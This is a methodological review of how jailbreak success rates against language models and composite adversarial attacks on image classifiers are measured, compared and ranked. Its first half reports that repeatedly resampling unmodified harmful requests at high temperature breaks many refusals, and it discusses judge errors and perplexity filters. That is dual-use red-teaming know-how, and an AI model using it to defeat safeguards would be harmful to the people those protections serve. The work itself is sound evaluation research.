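Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared at all. They define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

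- a success criterion, which states exactly which responses to a request count as undesirable
- a distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that the test requests represent
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints

These parts, together with a rule for combining several tries at one goal, define an attack success probability. The published success rate is an estimate of that probability, made with a finite list of requests and an imperfect judge.

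Two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense for the claim in question. Measurement validity means that each published rate accurately measures its own probability. The paper illustrates a failure of coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample wouldn't fix that comparison.

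### One response against 392

A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established automated attack. Both were tested on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper's method drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of the model's settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps, but the evaluation drew only one response, from the final prompt.

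The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also judge GCG on 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts. Without that run, nobody can tell from the two figures which method is better.

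They then tested how much the settings themselves contributed by drawing 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). The best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

The table of invented requests shows how this can happen. At low temperature, a request usually succeeds almost always or almost never, as in the right-hand column. Higher temperature lowers the success rate of many requests but raises that of others from nearly zero to a few percent. The average barely changes, but many more requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. The settings made the model more vulnerable mainly to an attacker with many tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate also rose more clearly with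 temperature.

### Asking again as a baseline

Junjie Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods has the same imbalance. It allowed each method about 50 tries per request but gave the baseline, the unmodified request, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 responses to each of the 160 requests, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 0.88 on this model, and most were below 0.6. A new method that reports its best result over many tries should therefore at least beat repeating the unmodified request.

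The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the 0.05 gap between them means little. The 0.83 is also weaker evidence about the model's safety than it seems, because some of the 160 requests are harmless. Of the ten requests in the category "Political Activities", the researchers found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two would clearly comply, and the other seven were borderline.

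Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default, asking Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times. One response per request had produced no successes under any of their three judges. With 100 responses, the success rate was 80% under the classifier from Huang's paper, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, 50% under a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. The stricter figures support the main point that repeated asking alone breaks many refusals, but suggest that the classifier's 0.83 is inflated.

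### Variants as extra tries

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measure how often an attack succeeds when the attacker may try every variant of a method. One family of attacks had 36 combinations of settings. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81 of 100 requests and the average one on about 16, but at least one of the 36 succeeded on every request. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination succeeded on 17% of requests, and at least one of the 36 succeeded on 43%.

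This is the language-model counterpart of union accuracy. It is the right figure for an attacker who may try everything, but it gives the attacker 36 responses per request, compared with one for the best single combination.

Maple and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that variants complement each other by breaking different requests. Their results for PAIR, an automated attack with three prompt templates, allow a rough check. After one round against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and the three together on 48%. If their successes were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. After three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and the measured rate was 88%. The templates' successes therefore overlap about as much as chance predicts, or slightly more.

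To find out whether using different templates helps, an evaluator would have to run the best template three times on each request and compare that with the union of the three templates. If every request had the same 24% chance of success on each try, three tries with the best template would succeed on 56% of requests, more than the union did. That figure would be lower if the chance varied between requests.

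### Errors by the judge

The success criterion is an ideal, and a judge only approximates it. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected success rate on single responses is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true attack success probability (not the shape value above). Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the measured rate is 0.60, which implies that the judge recognises 90% of successes and accepts 30% of failures. On the other, it is 0.46, which implies 76% and 16%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make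 the comparison fair.

Changing the judge can also reverse the robustness ranking of real systems. In one cited case, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, under a ChatGPT judge.

Boreiko and colleagues measured such errors. Two of them labelled 2,000 responses without knowing which attack or model had produced them, and the team then ran several automatic judges on the same responses. The last two columns below show the formula's results for two invented true rates.

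| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes missed | Measured rate if the truth is 50% | Measured rate if the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with the team's instructions | 10% | 6% | 52% | 14% |
| HarmBench's judge | 4% | 18% | 43% | 8% |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 3% | 42% | 31% | 6% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 8% | 52% | 28% | 10% |

When an attack's true success rate is low, most of its measured successes can be judge errors. The judge's error rates are also averages over models and attacks. The team's main results use HarmBench's judge on 300 requests. If that judge counted 4% of failures as successes for every attack and model, an attack that never worked would score about 12 successes. Yet several combinations of attack and model had a measured rate of 0.00, so the judge must make fewer errors on some combinations than on others.

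Errors also accumulate over tries. If a judge had a 4% chance of wrongly accepting each harmless response, and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 50 harmless responses about 87% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar responses, but the calculation shows why a judge that works well on single responses may fail on the best of many.

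In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the judges' scores differed most for an attack that uses translation. Under a keyword judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, it had the highest success rate of the eight attacks, 96.0%. Under a language model following a detailed scoring guide, it had the lowest, 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest, though. Another attack scored 0% under the trained classifier and 37.3% under the scoring guide.

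### One limit for all texts

Tries can be counted, but the text itself also needs a limit. Boreiko and colleagues built one that works like a fixed perturbation set. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. The counts give the probability $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ of each token after the one before it. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

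$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

Rare pairs raise the score, so gibberish scores high and ordinary sentences score low. A prompt is allowed if all its windows score below a threshold set so that 99.9% of normal text passes. Every attack is limited to one message and is tested against the same protective system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before the conversation. The team reports how much computation each attack uses. As with a norm ball, anyone can check a finished prompt against the limit without knowing how the attacker made it.

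The team ran five attacks on ten models, first without the limit and then in versions adapted to it. The average success rate fell from 89% to 82% for PRS, the strongest attack, and from 28% to 24% for GCG. The rates for the other three attacks changed by at most 3 points. The original versions of PRS and GCG almost never passed the limit. An evaluator who tested only those versions would have estimated the limit's set effect on PRS at nearly 89 points, instead of the roughly 7 points measured with the adapted version.

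Some measured success rates rose under the limit, which the true rates can't do. The BEAST attack, for example, succeeded on 3% of 300 requests to Llama 2 7B without the limit and on 5% with it. That difference of about six successes is small enough to come from chance or a slightly better search.

With a stricter threshold that 95% of normal text passes, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests, but the filter would also reject the other 5% of normal text. Language matters even more. At the 99.9% level, the filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful test requests in English, 29.0% after translation into German, 68.7% after translation into Finnish, and none in Chinese. Because the collection is mostly English, the limit excludes many fluent prompts in other languages, much as a small norm ball excludes harmless shifts of an image.

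### Equal calls or equal compute

A comparison by He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model, up to 100 per request. It counted every response, including refusals and responses that an attack uses only for exploration. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP led repeated random variation of the prompt 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, random variation led 96.0% to 91.5%. Similarly, Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that was weaker on one try was ahead after 15 tries. A ranking of attacks therefore holds only for a stated number of tries.

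He and colleagues chose to count calls because every attack on a hosted model needs them and anyone can count them. But this count leaves out other resources that attacks use. The attack with the highest average success rate, 98.7%, averaged only 3.9 calls to the target, partly because it first made many calls to the attacker's own model. Another reached 90.7% with eight fixed templates, but the count leaves out the work people put into writing them. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also exclude attacks that unfold over several messages.

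In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the attacker's total computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs). If one model answers a harmful request on the first try and another on the tenth, the attack success rate within ten tries is 100% for both, although the second required far more computation. Plotting success against computation shows the difference. On one 8-billion-parameter model, reaching 50% success took 521 trillion operations with GCG and 41 trillion with a template attack, under the same limit of ten steps.

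The comparison is less clear between models of different sizes. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one from the same family. But each step takes about 14 times as much computation on the larger model, so most of the increase would appear even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both. Attackers usually can't calculate the number of operations for a hosted model, and they pay the provider's price per call.

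The two compute-based studies disagree about whether increasing the computation an attack needs protects a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it can, just as making the attack fail can. Boreiko and colleagues compared their word-pair filter with a perplexity filter that uses a language model. The PRS attack succeeded on 62% of requests against both, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based filter. They say this extra computation gives a false sense of security.

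Both can be right if the threat model states the compute budget. An attacker with little compute may fail against the filter that takes more compute to break, while one with plenty does equally well against both. The measured compute is only an upper bound on what the best attacker would need. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attack prompts made against one model succeeded on 15% of requests to another, without the compute needed to optimise against the second model.

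### What a failed attack can prove

Evaluators also use the number of tries to argue that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response, the true rate of harmful responses is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to one response to a prompt from the same population. At a rate of 0.57% per try, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time.

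The bound also depends on what counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would have to start over, with a different operator or random seed.

A failed campaign is evidence of safety to the extent that the campaign fails more often against safe models than against unsafe ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe, and even five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the attack is a useful safety test. Kaur recommends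 estimating the success rate against unsafe models on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability.

Anthropic's report on Claude 2 states that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. The evaluators drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't state how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which Kaur considers more relevant to users.

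## How should composite results be reported and ranked?

A composite evaluation produces an accuracy for each kind of change, one for each budget, and at least one for the combinations. A leaderboard needs a single number per model, and the choice of that number can change which model comes first.

### Four scores for two defences

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on $K$ perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_K$. The average accuracy is the mean of the $K$ separate accuracies. Union accuracy counts an image only if the model labels it correctly throughout every one of the sets. Accuracy under full composition also requires the model to withstand every mixture at full budget. If each component has a setting that changes nothing, the true values satisfy

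$$\mathrm{RA}(S_{\circ})\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}\Big(\bigcup_k S_k\Big)\ \le\ \min_k \mathrm{RA}(S_k)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{RA}(S_k).$$

The inequalities order the scores for any one model, but they do not determine which of two models does better on a given score. The table shows two hypothetical defences that each label 80% of unaltered images correctly.

| Score | Defence A | Defence B | Higher |
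|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 60% | 48% | A |
| Rotation alone | 44% | 46% | B |
| Average of the two | 52% | 47% | A |
| Union | 30% | 40% | B |
| Full-budget composition | 22% | 12% | A |

Out of every 100 images, defence A misclassifies 20 under noise and 36 under rotation, including 6 under both. Defence B misclassifies 32 and 34, including 26 under both. B therefore classifies more images correctly when the attacker may choose either change. But many of the images B still classifies correctly are close to being misclassified, and applying both changes at once causes errors on another 28 of them, compared with 8 for A.

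Average accuracy suits changes that arrive with known frequencies, such as weather. It depends on those frequencies, and B has the higher average if fewer than one in seven changes is noise. Union accuracy suits an attacker who picks one kind of change for each image, and accuracy under the composition suits one who may apply all of them together. Listing nearly the same attack twice shifts the average but barely affects union accuracy.

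The fourth option is to plot accuracy against budget. Suppose the same two defences face noise of increasing size, measured in levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Noise budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 71% | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Defence B | 80% | 62% | 48% | 30% | 10% |

A leads at 8 levels and B at 16. If straight lines join the points, the average height of the curve up to 16 levels is 53.3% for A and 51.0% for B, but up to 32 levels it is 29.6% for A and 35.5% for B. The ranking depends on where the curve stops, so summarising a curve in one number still involves choosing a budget.

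The word "composite" can also describe the score rather than the attack. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) defines a "composite robustness score" that averages three measures of an attack's effect. It computes this score as an average over perturbation methods and for the worst case. The name does not imply that any attack combines several changes.

### Union accuracies in 2026

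The same reversal between average and union occurs in real results. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) trains a network in which a router sends each image to one of four sets of parameters, called experts, at a few layers. One expert comes from a model chosen for accuracy on unaltered images, and the others come from models chosen for robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise.

They compare it with MSD, the training method of Maini and colleagues, and ERMC, an earlier method that connects networks robust to different norms. They ran AutoAttack separately in each ball, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and 75, 2.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet-100. Each average below is the mean of the three separate accuracies.

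| Method | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, average | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 23.88% | 15.86% | 44.44% | 37.52% |
| MSD | 25.21% | 15.21% | 50.03% | 35.84% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 28.20% | 18.23% | 54.64% | 39.65% |

On both datasets, MSD has a higher average accuracy than ERMC but a lower union accuracy. On ImageNet-100, MSD's advantage comes from ℓ1 attacks, under which its accuracy is 62.10% and ERMC's is 42.18%. But both networks misclassify the most images under ℓ∞ attacks, where ERMC's accuracy is 40.46% and MSD's is 38.20%. Extra ℓ1 robustness doesn't raise union accuracy on images that a network already misclassifies under ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-100, ERMC's lead in union accuracy is only 0.65 points and could be chance, since the union figures vary by about 0.4 points between runs.

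Robust CurveMoE leads on both scores. With experts at five layers instead of three, its union accuracy rises to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100.

These union accuracies are upper bounds, and another experiment by Zhang and Wang suggests that some of them are too high. They ran an ℓ∞ attack that tries to make the router choose the ℓ1 expert and that expert misclassify the image. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, both below the union accuracies in the table. If that attack used the same ℓ∞ budgets, the true union accuracies are no higher than these figures.

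The targeted attack also reverses the ranking of two versions of the network. On ImageNet-100, a looser rule for admitting experts raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.96% to 47.53% under AutoAttack but lowered it from 38.18% to 15.67% under the targeted attack.

### Scores that adjust for difficulty

Averaging raw accuracies gives little weight to hard attacks, since every model scores low on them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, correct for this by dividing by an achievable accuracy. For an attack $A$ at six budgets $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, their Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) is

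$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at a given budget. ATA is the best accuracy that a network of a fixed design reached at that budget after training directly against the attack. A UAR of 50 therefore means that the model's accuracy, summed over the six budgets, is half the total for networks trained against the attack.

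mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, fog, snow and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on these attacks, so that the score measures robustness to unseen attacks.

For networks trained on ImageNet-100, raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 levels raised the UAR for ℓ∞ noise from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. A network trained against ℓ2 noise had a lower UAR for ℓ∞ noise than the 16-level network, 79.6, but a much higher mUAR, 50.7. Ranking by ℓ∞ results alone would therefore favor the network that did worse on average against the six other attacks. *Position* (2024) describes a later benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues that extends the approach to 18 attacks.

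Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use a similar adjustment on CIFAR-10. They tested 16 published models on nine attack types, including noise, colour shifts, pixel displacement and changes with a limited LPIPS distance. Each type had 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) for one attack is

$$\mathrm{CR}(A)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the model under }A}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against }A},$$

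where ResNet-18 is a fairly small standard network. One leaderboard ranks models by their average CR over the 180 attacks and another by their lowest.

The average and worst-case leaderboards have different leaders. A network trained with extra data against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise has the best average, 67.76. The best worst-case score is only 3.30, from a network trained with LPIPS-bounded attacks and the variation penalty that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022. The top three networks on the worst-case list are fourth, fifth and sixth on the average list, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%.

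A worst-case CR of 3.30 means that at least one attack reduces the network's accuracy to 3.3% or less, since the ResNet-18 accuracy in the denominator cannot exceed 100%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right 10% of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude from this that no defence beats random guessing in the worst case.

The worst-case CR depends heavily on the hardest attack in the collection. In one experiment, longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst-case CR. When measured separately for each attack type, the worst-case CR rose with longer training for all except elastic warping. Leaving out elastic warping would have reversed the worst-case conclusion about longer training.

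The benchmark also reports a stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and other attacks of similar difficulty. Lower is better, and the values on the worst-case list range from 1.75 to 5,823. The model with 1.75 had no adversarial training. The benchmark lists one of the 181 attacks (0.55%) as seen in that model's training, apparently the unaltered images. If so, the model's constant covers only attacks about as easy as no attack, while the other models' constants cover a wide range of noise or LPIPS-bounded changes. Readers can therefore learn very little by comparing the constants of models trained so differently.

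Neither mUAR nor MultiRobustBench combines two changes on one image, and neither measures union accuracy. A single attack can cause a low CR, while an image counts towards union accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Dai and colleagues object that the rotations and colour shifts in *CARBEN*'s composite attacks apply to the whole image and are weaker than attacks that adjust each pixel individually. That is a reasonable objection to *CARBEN* as a general measure of robustness, but strong separate attacks cannot replace a test of combinations, as the toy defence B shows.

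### Ranking by the whole curve

RobustBench, like most leaderboards, uses one budget per norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. It proposes ranking models by the whole curve across budgets instead.

For each image, they search for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. They chose a combination of attacks on 17 models and checked it on 13 others, with up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Let $d(x;f)$ be the size of the smallest successful change they find, or 0 if the model $f$ is wrong without any change. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with $d(x;f)>\epsilon$.

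Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a model's curve by the area under a "defence frontier". The frontier takes, for each image, the largest $d$ of any model in the comparison. An image adds to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its $d$ and nothing afterwards, so the area equals the average of $d$. The index therefore simplifies to

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d(x_i;f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d(x_i;g)},$$

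where $g$ runs over all models in the comparison. A DOI of 100% would mean that no other model needed a larger change on any image.

The 30 defences are 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, each tested on 1,000 images per norm. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models, with each model's DOI and its rank among the 20. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes.

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
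|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |
| ℓ1 only | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| ℓ2 only | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| ℓ∞ only | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |

The model by Maini and colleagues, in the first row, ranks near the top under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but 15th under ℓ∞, although its training included ℓ∞ noise. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training set.

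Scionis and colleagues rank models separately for each norm and offer no combined score. Combining the norms brings back the problem in the toy table, because the top-ranked model depends on how the scores are combined. The ℓ1-trained model has the highest mean DOI over the four norms, 65.6%, but the ℓ2-trained model has the highest minimum, 50.1%.

Ranking models by the curve instead of by accuracy at one budget can reverse a large lead. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the union-trained model keeps 58.9% accuracy, while a model trained against ℓ∞ noise keeps 70.3%. Their ℓ2 curves cross at a larger budget, and the union-trained model scores slightly higher on DOI, 60.4% to 59.5%.

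Whether that reversal is useful depends on whether the large budgets matter. An image on which the model withstands 32 levels of noise adds four times as much to the DOI as one on which it withstands 8. As discussed earlier, ℓ∞ changes of 25 levels reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, so a model can gain DOI by keeping the original label on images it no longer fits. Cutting the curve off at the largest budget that preserves labels would avoid this, but would require choosing a budget again.

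The index also depends on the models in the comparison. Adding a model that needs larger changes on some images raises the frontier and lowers the other models' DOI. Adding a model with misleading gradients would have the same effect, because the attacks would overestimate its $d$. Scionis and colleagues limit the first problem by fixing a reference pool, and acknowledge that their gradient-based attacks cannot reliably test models with masked gradients.

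The attack combination is also not always stronger than AutoAttack. At AutoAttack's reference budgets, it did at least as well on 29 of the 30 models under ℓ2 and on 20 under ℓ1, but on only 13 under ℓ∞. On the 13 held-out models, it fell short under ℓ∞ by only about 0.2 points on average.

Evaluating models one norm at a time can mislead anyone choosing between them. To show how to save computation, Scionis and colleagues compare the union-trained model with the ℓ∞-trained model from the table. After 4,000 passes, the union-trained model's ℓ∞ curve is already below the ℓ∞-trained model's, and they conclude that a practitioner can discard the union-trained one. This is reasonable if only ℓ∞ noise matters, but the union-trained model ranks 11 places higher than the ℓ∞-trained model under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and 9 places higher under ℓ2.

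### Comparing defences trained on different sets

A developer who trains against a composite set and reports results only on that set has an advantage over one who prepared for a single norm. Dai and colleagues describe this with knowledge sets, the attacks a developer may use while training and selecting a model. A developer has full knowledge if the knowledge set equals the test set, and partial knowledge if it covers only some of the test attacks. Comparing a composite-trained model with an ℓ∞-trained model on the composite set therefore measures the difference in preparation as well as the quality of the methods.

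Reporting only the ℓ∞ set is unfair in the other direction, because the composite-trained model lost some ℓ∞ accuracy in exchange for resistance to other changes. For the union-trained and ℓ∞-trained models in the table above, the lowest accuracies under either AutoAttack or the new combination show how much each model loses.

| Test set | Union-trained | ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.5% | 66.5% |
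| ℓ1, 12 | 40.3% | 7.8% |

Reporting either row alone would make one method look far superior. The GAT network of Hsiung and colleagues shows the same trade-off on the *CARBEN* leaderboard, where it beat the second entry under all six changes but trailed it under AutoAttack.

A third test, on changes that neither developer used, helps separate general robustness from preparation. Neither of the two models in the table trained on ℓ0 changes, and on these the union-trained model has the higher DOI, 64.6% to 36.0%. The comparison should also match network size and the amount of training data, or at least state them. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, extra data raised the average CR but left the worst-case CR about the same, so whether extra data gives an advantage depends on the score used.

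### Does a lower worst-norm accuracy correct the ℓ∞ figure?

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing framework and argues that evaluation with ℓ∞ alone "overestimates robustness", based on ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. On average, the models' mean accuracy across several norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy on the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the detailed results.

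The worst-case figure is the lowest accuracy on any single norm, in this case ℓ1. Union accuracy, which the figure does not measure, could be lower. Talluri lists four ℓ1 budgets, from 1 to 10, but does not state which one produced the 23.5 points. Talluri also used only one ℓ1 attack, the elastic-net method.

Both choices matter. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 11 had trained against ℓ∞ noise and kept some accuracy at 8/255. Under stronger attacks at an ℓ1 budget of 12, their accuracy was 36 to 59 points lower than the ℓ∞ figure, with an average difference of 51 points. The 23.5-point gap therefore depends on an unstated budget and may understate how weak such models are against ℓ1 noise.

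In either case, the gap does not correct the ℓ∞ figure. In one of Talluri's examples, the strongest model has 70.69% accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy in that ball. Only an adversarial example inside the ball can show that the true value is lower, and most useful ℓ1 changes lie outside because they alter a few pixels by much more than 8 levels. The ℓ∞ attacks in the study were FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, the adaptive version of PGD that AutoAttack already includes. In the earlier decomposition, the 23.5-point difference compares two different sets and includes no measured search effect.

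The word "overestimates" is justified if someone has read the ℓ∞ accuracy as robustness to noise in general. Talluri gives the example of a 40% pass mark, which the same model meets on ℓ∞ alone, and writes that multi-norm testing rightly downgrades the model. But 70.69 minus 23.5 is 47.19, so by these numbers the model would still pass. A pass mark for several norms needs a stated budget for each norm, and the result should be a union accuracy if the attacker may choose the norm for each image.

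Talluri also uses the name "competitiveness ratio" for a different formula, a model's mean accuracy over the norms divided by its best accuracy on any one norm. A model with 20% accuracy on all three norms scores 1, while a model with 70%, 60% and 50% scores 0.86. The weaker model scores higher because the formula compares each model only with itself. A paper that reports a ratio should therefore also report the accuracies used to compute it.

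### A specification for composite results

Two robust accuracies, like two jailbreak success rates, are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Readers can check this for a composite attack if the paper states ten things. The table lists them for Hsiung and colleagues' six-component attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Item | Entry for the six-component attack |
|---|---|
| Components | Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast, ℓ∞ noise |
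| Intervals | Hue −π to π; saturation and contrast 0.7 to 1.3; rotation −10 to 10 degrees; brightness −0.2 to 0.2; noise up to 8/255 |
| Order rule | Any of the 720 orders, chosen by the search for each image |
| Repetition | Each component once |
| Global cap | None |
| Clipping | To the valid pixel range after every stage |
| Search cost | Up to five rounds with ten gradient steps per component, or 300 steps per image, plus the updates to the order |
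| Results on the old set (noise of 8/255) | 49.2% under AutoAttack; add the composite attack with the other five components set to change nothing |
| Results on the new set | 3.7% with the scheduled order, 10.8% with a random order; add AutoAttack on randomly transformed images |
| Per-example outputs | For each image: final image, order, six strengths, noise pattern, and which attacks succeeded |

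The old and new sets have separate rows because a reader needs both to work out how much of the fall from 49.2% to 3.7% comes from the search and how much comes from the set. The entries that begin with "add" complete the two-by-two design.

The first two rows should be precise enough for someone else to rebuild the set. For rotation, they should include the interpolation rule and the colour that fills the empty corners. If the intervals come from a test with human raters, the paper should report what the raters judged.

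Each reported rate needs a stated denominator. On this network, the scheduled attack has a success rate of 95.8% and leaves 3.7% accuracy. The success rate covers only the images the network classified correctly before the attack, while the accuracy covers the whole test set. A reader who took the success rate as a share of the whole test set would expect 4.2% accuracy.

The amount of computation used in the search matters most when a paper claims a better attack, since extra gradient steps alone can improve the result. It matters less for the defence's robustness figure, because any successful example within the allowed perturbation set counts, however long the search took.

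With a per-example record of which attack broke which image, other researchers can compute scores that the paper left out, such as the union accuracy, the average, or a paired comparison of two attacks. Saving the noise pattern along with the final image also lets them check the budgets, which they can't do from the final image alone because contrast or rotation may alter the noise after it is added. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the image and noise arrays together take about 250 megabytes at four bytes per value.

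With these files, an evaluator can apply the components to each original image in the recorded order and at the recorded strengths, then check that the result matches the saved image. The check also catches a component that ran twice, a strength outside its interval, or a success that disappears when the software rounds the image to whole pixel values.
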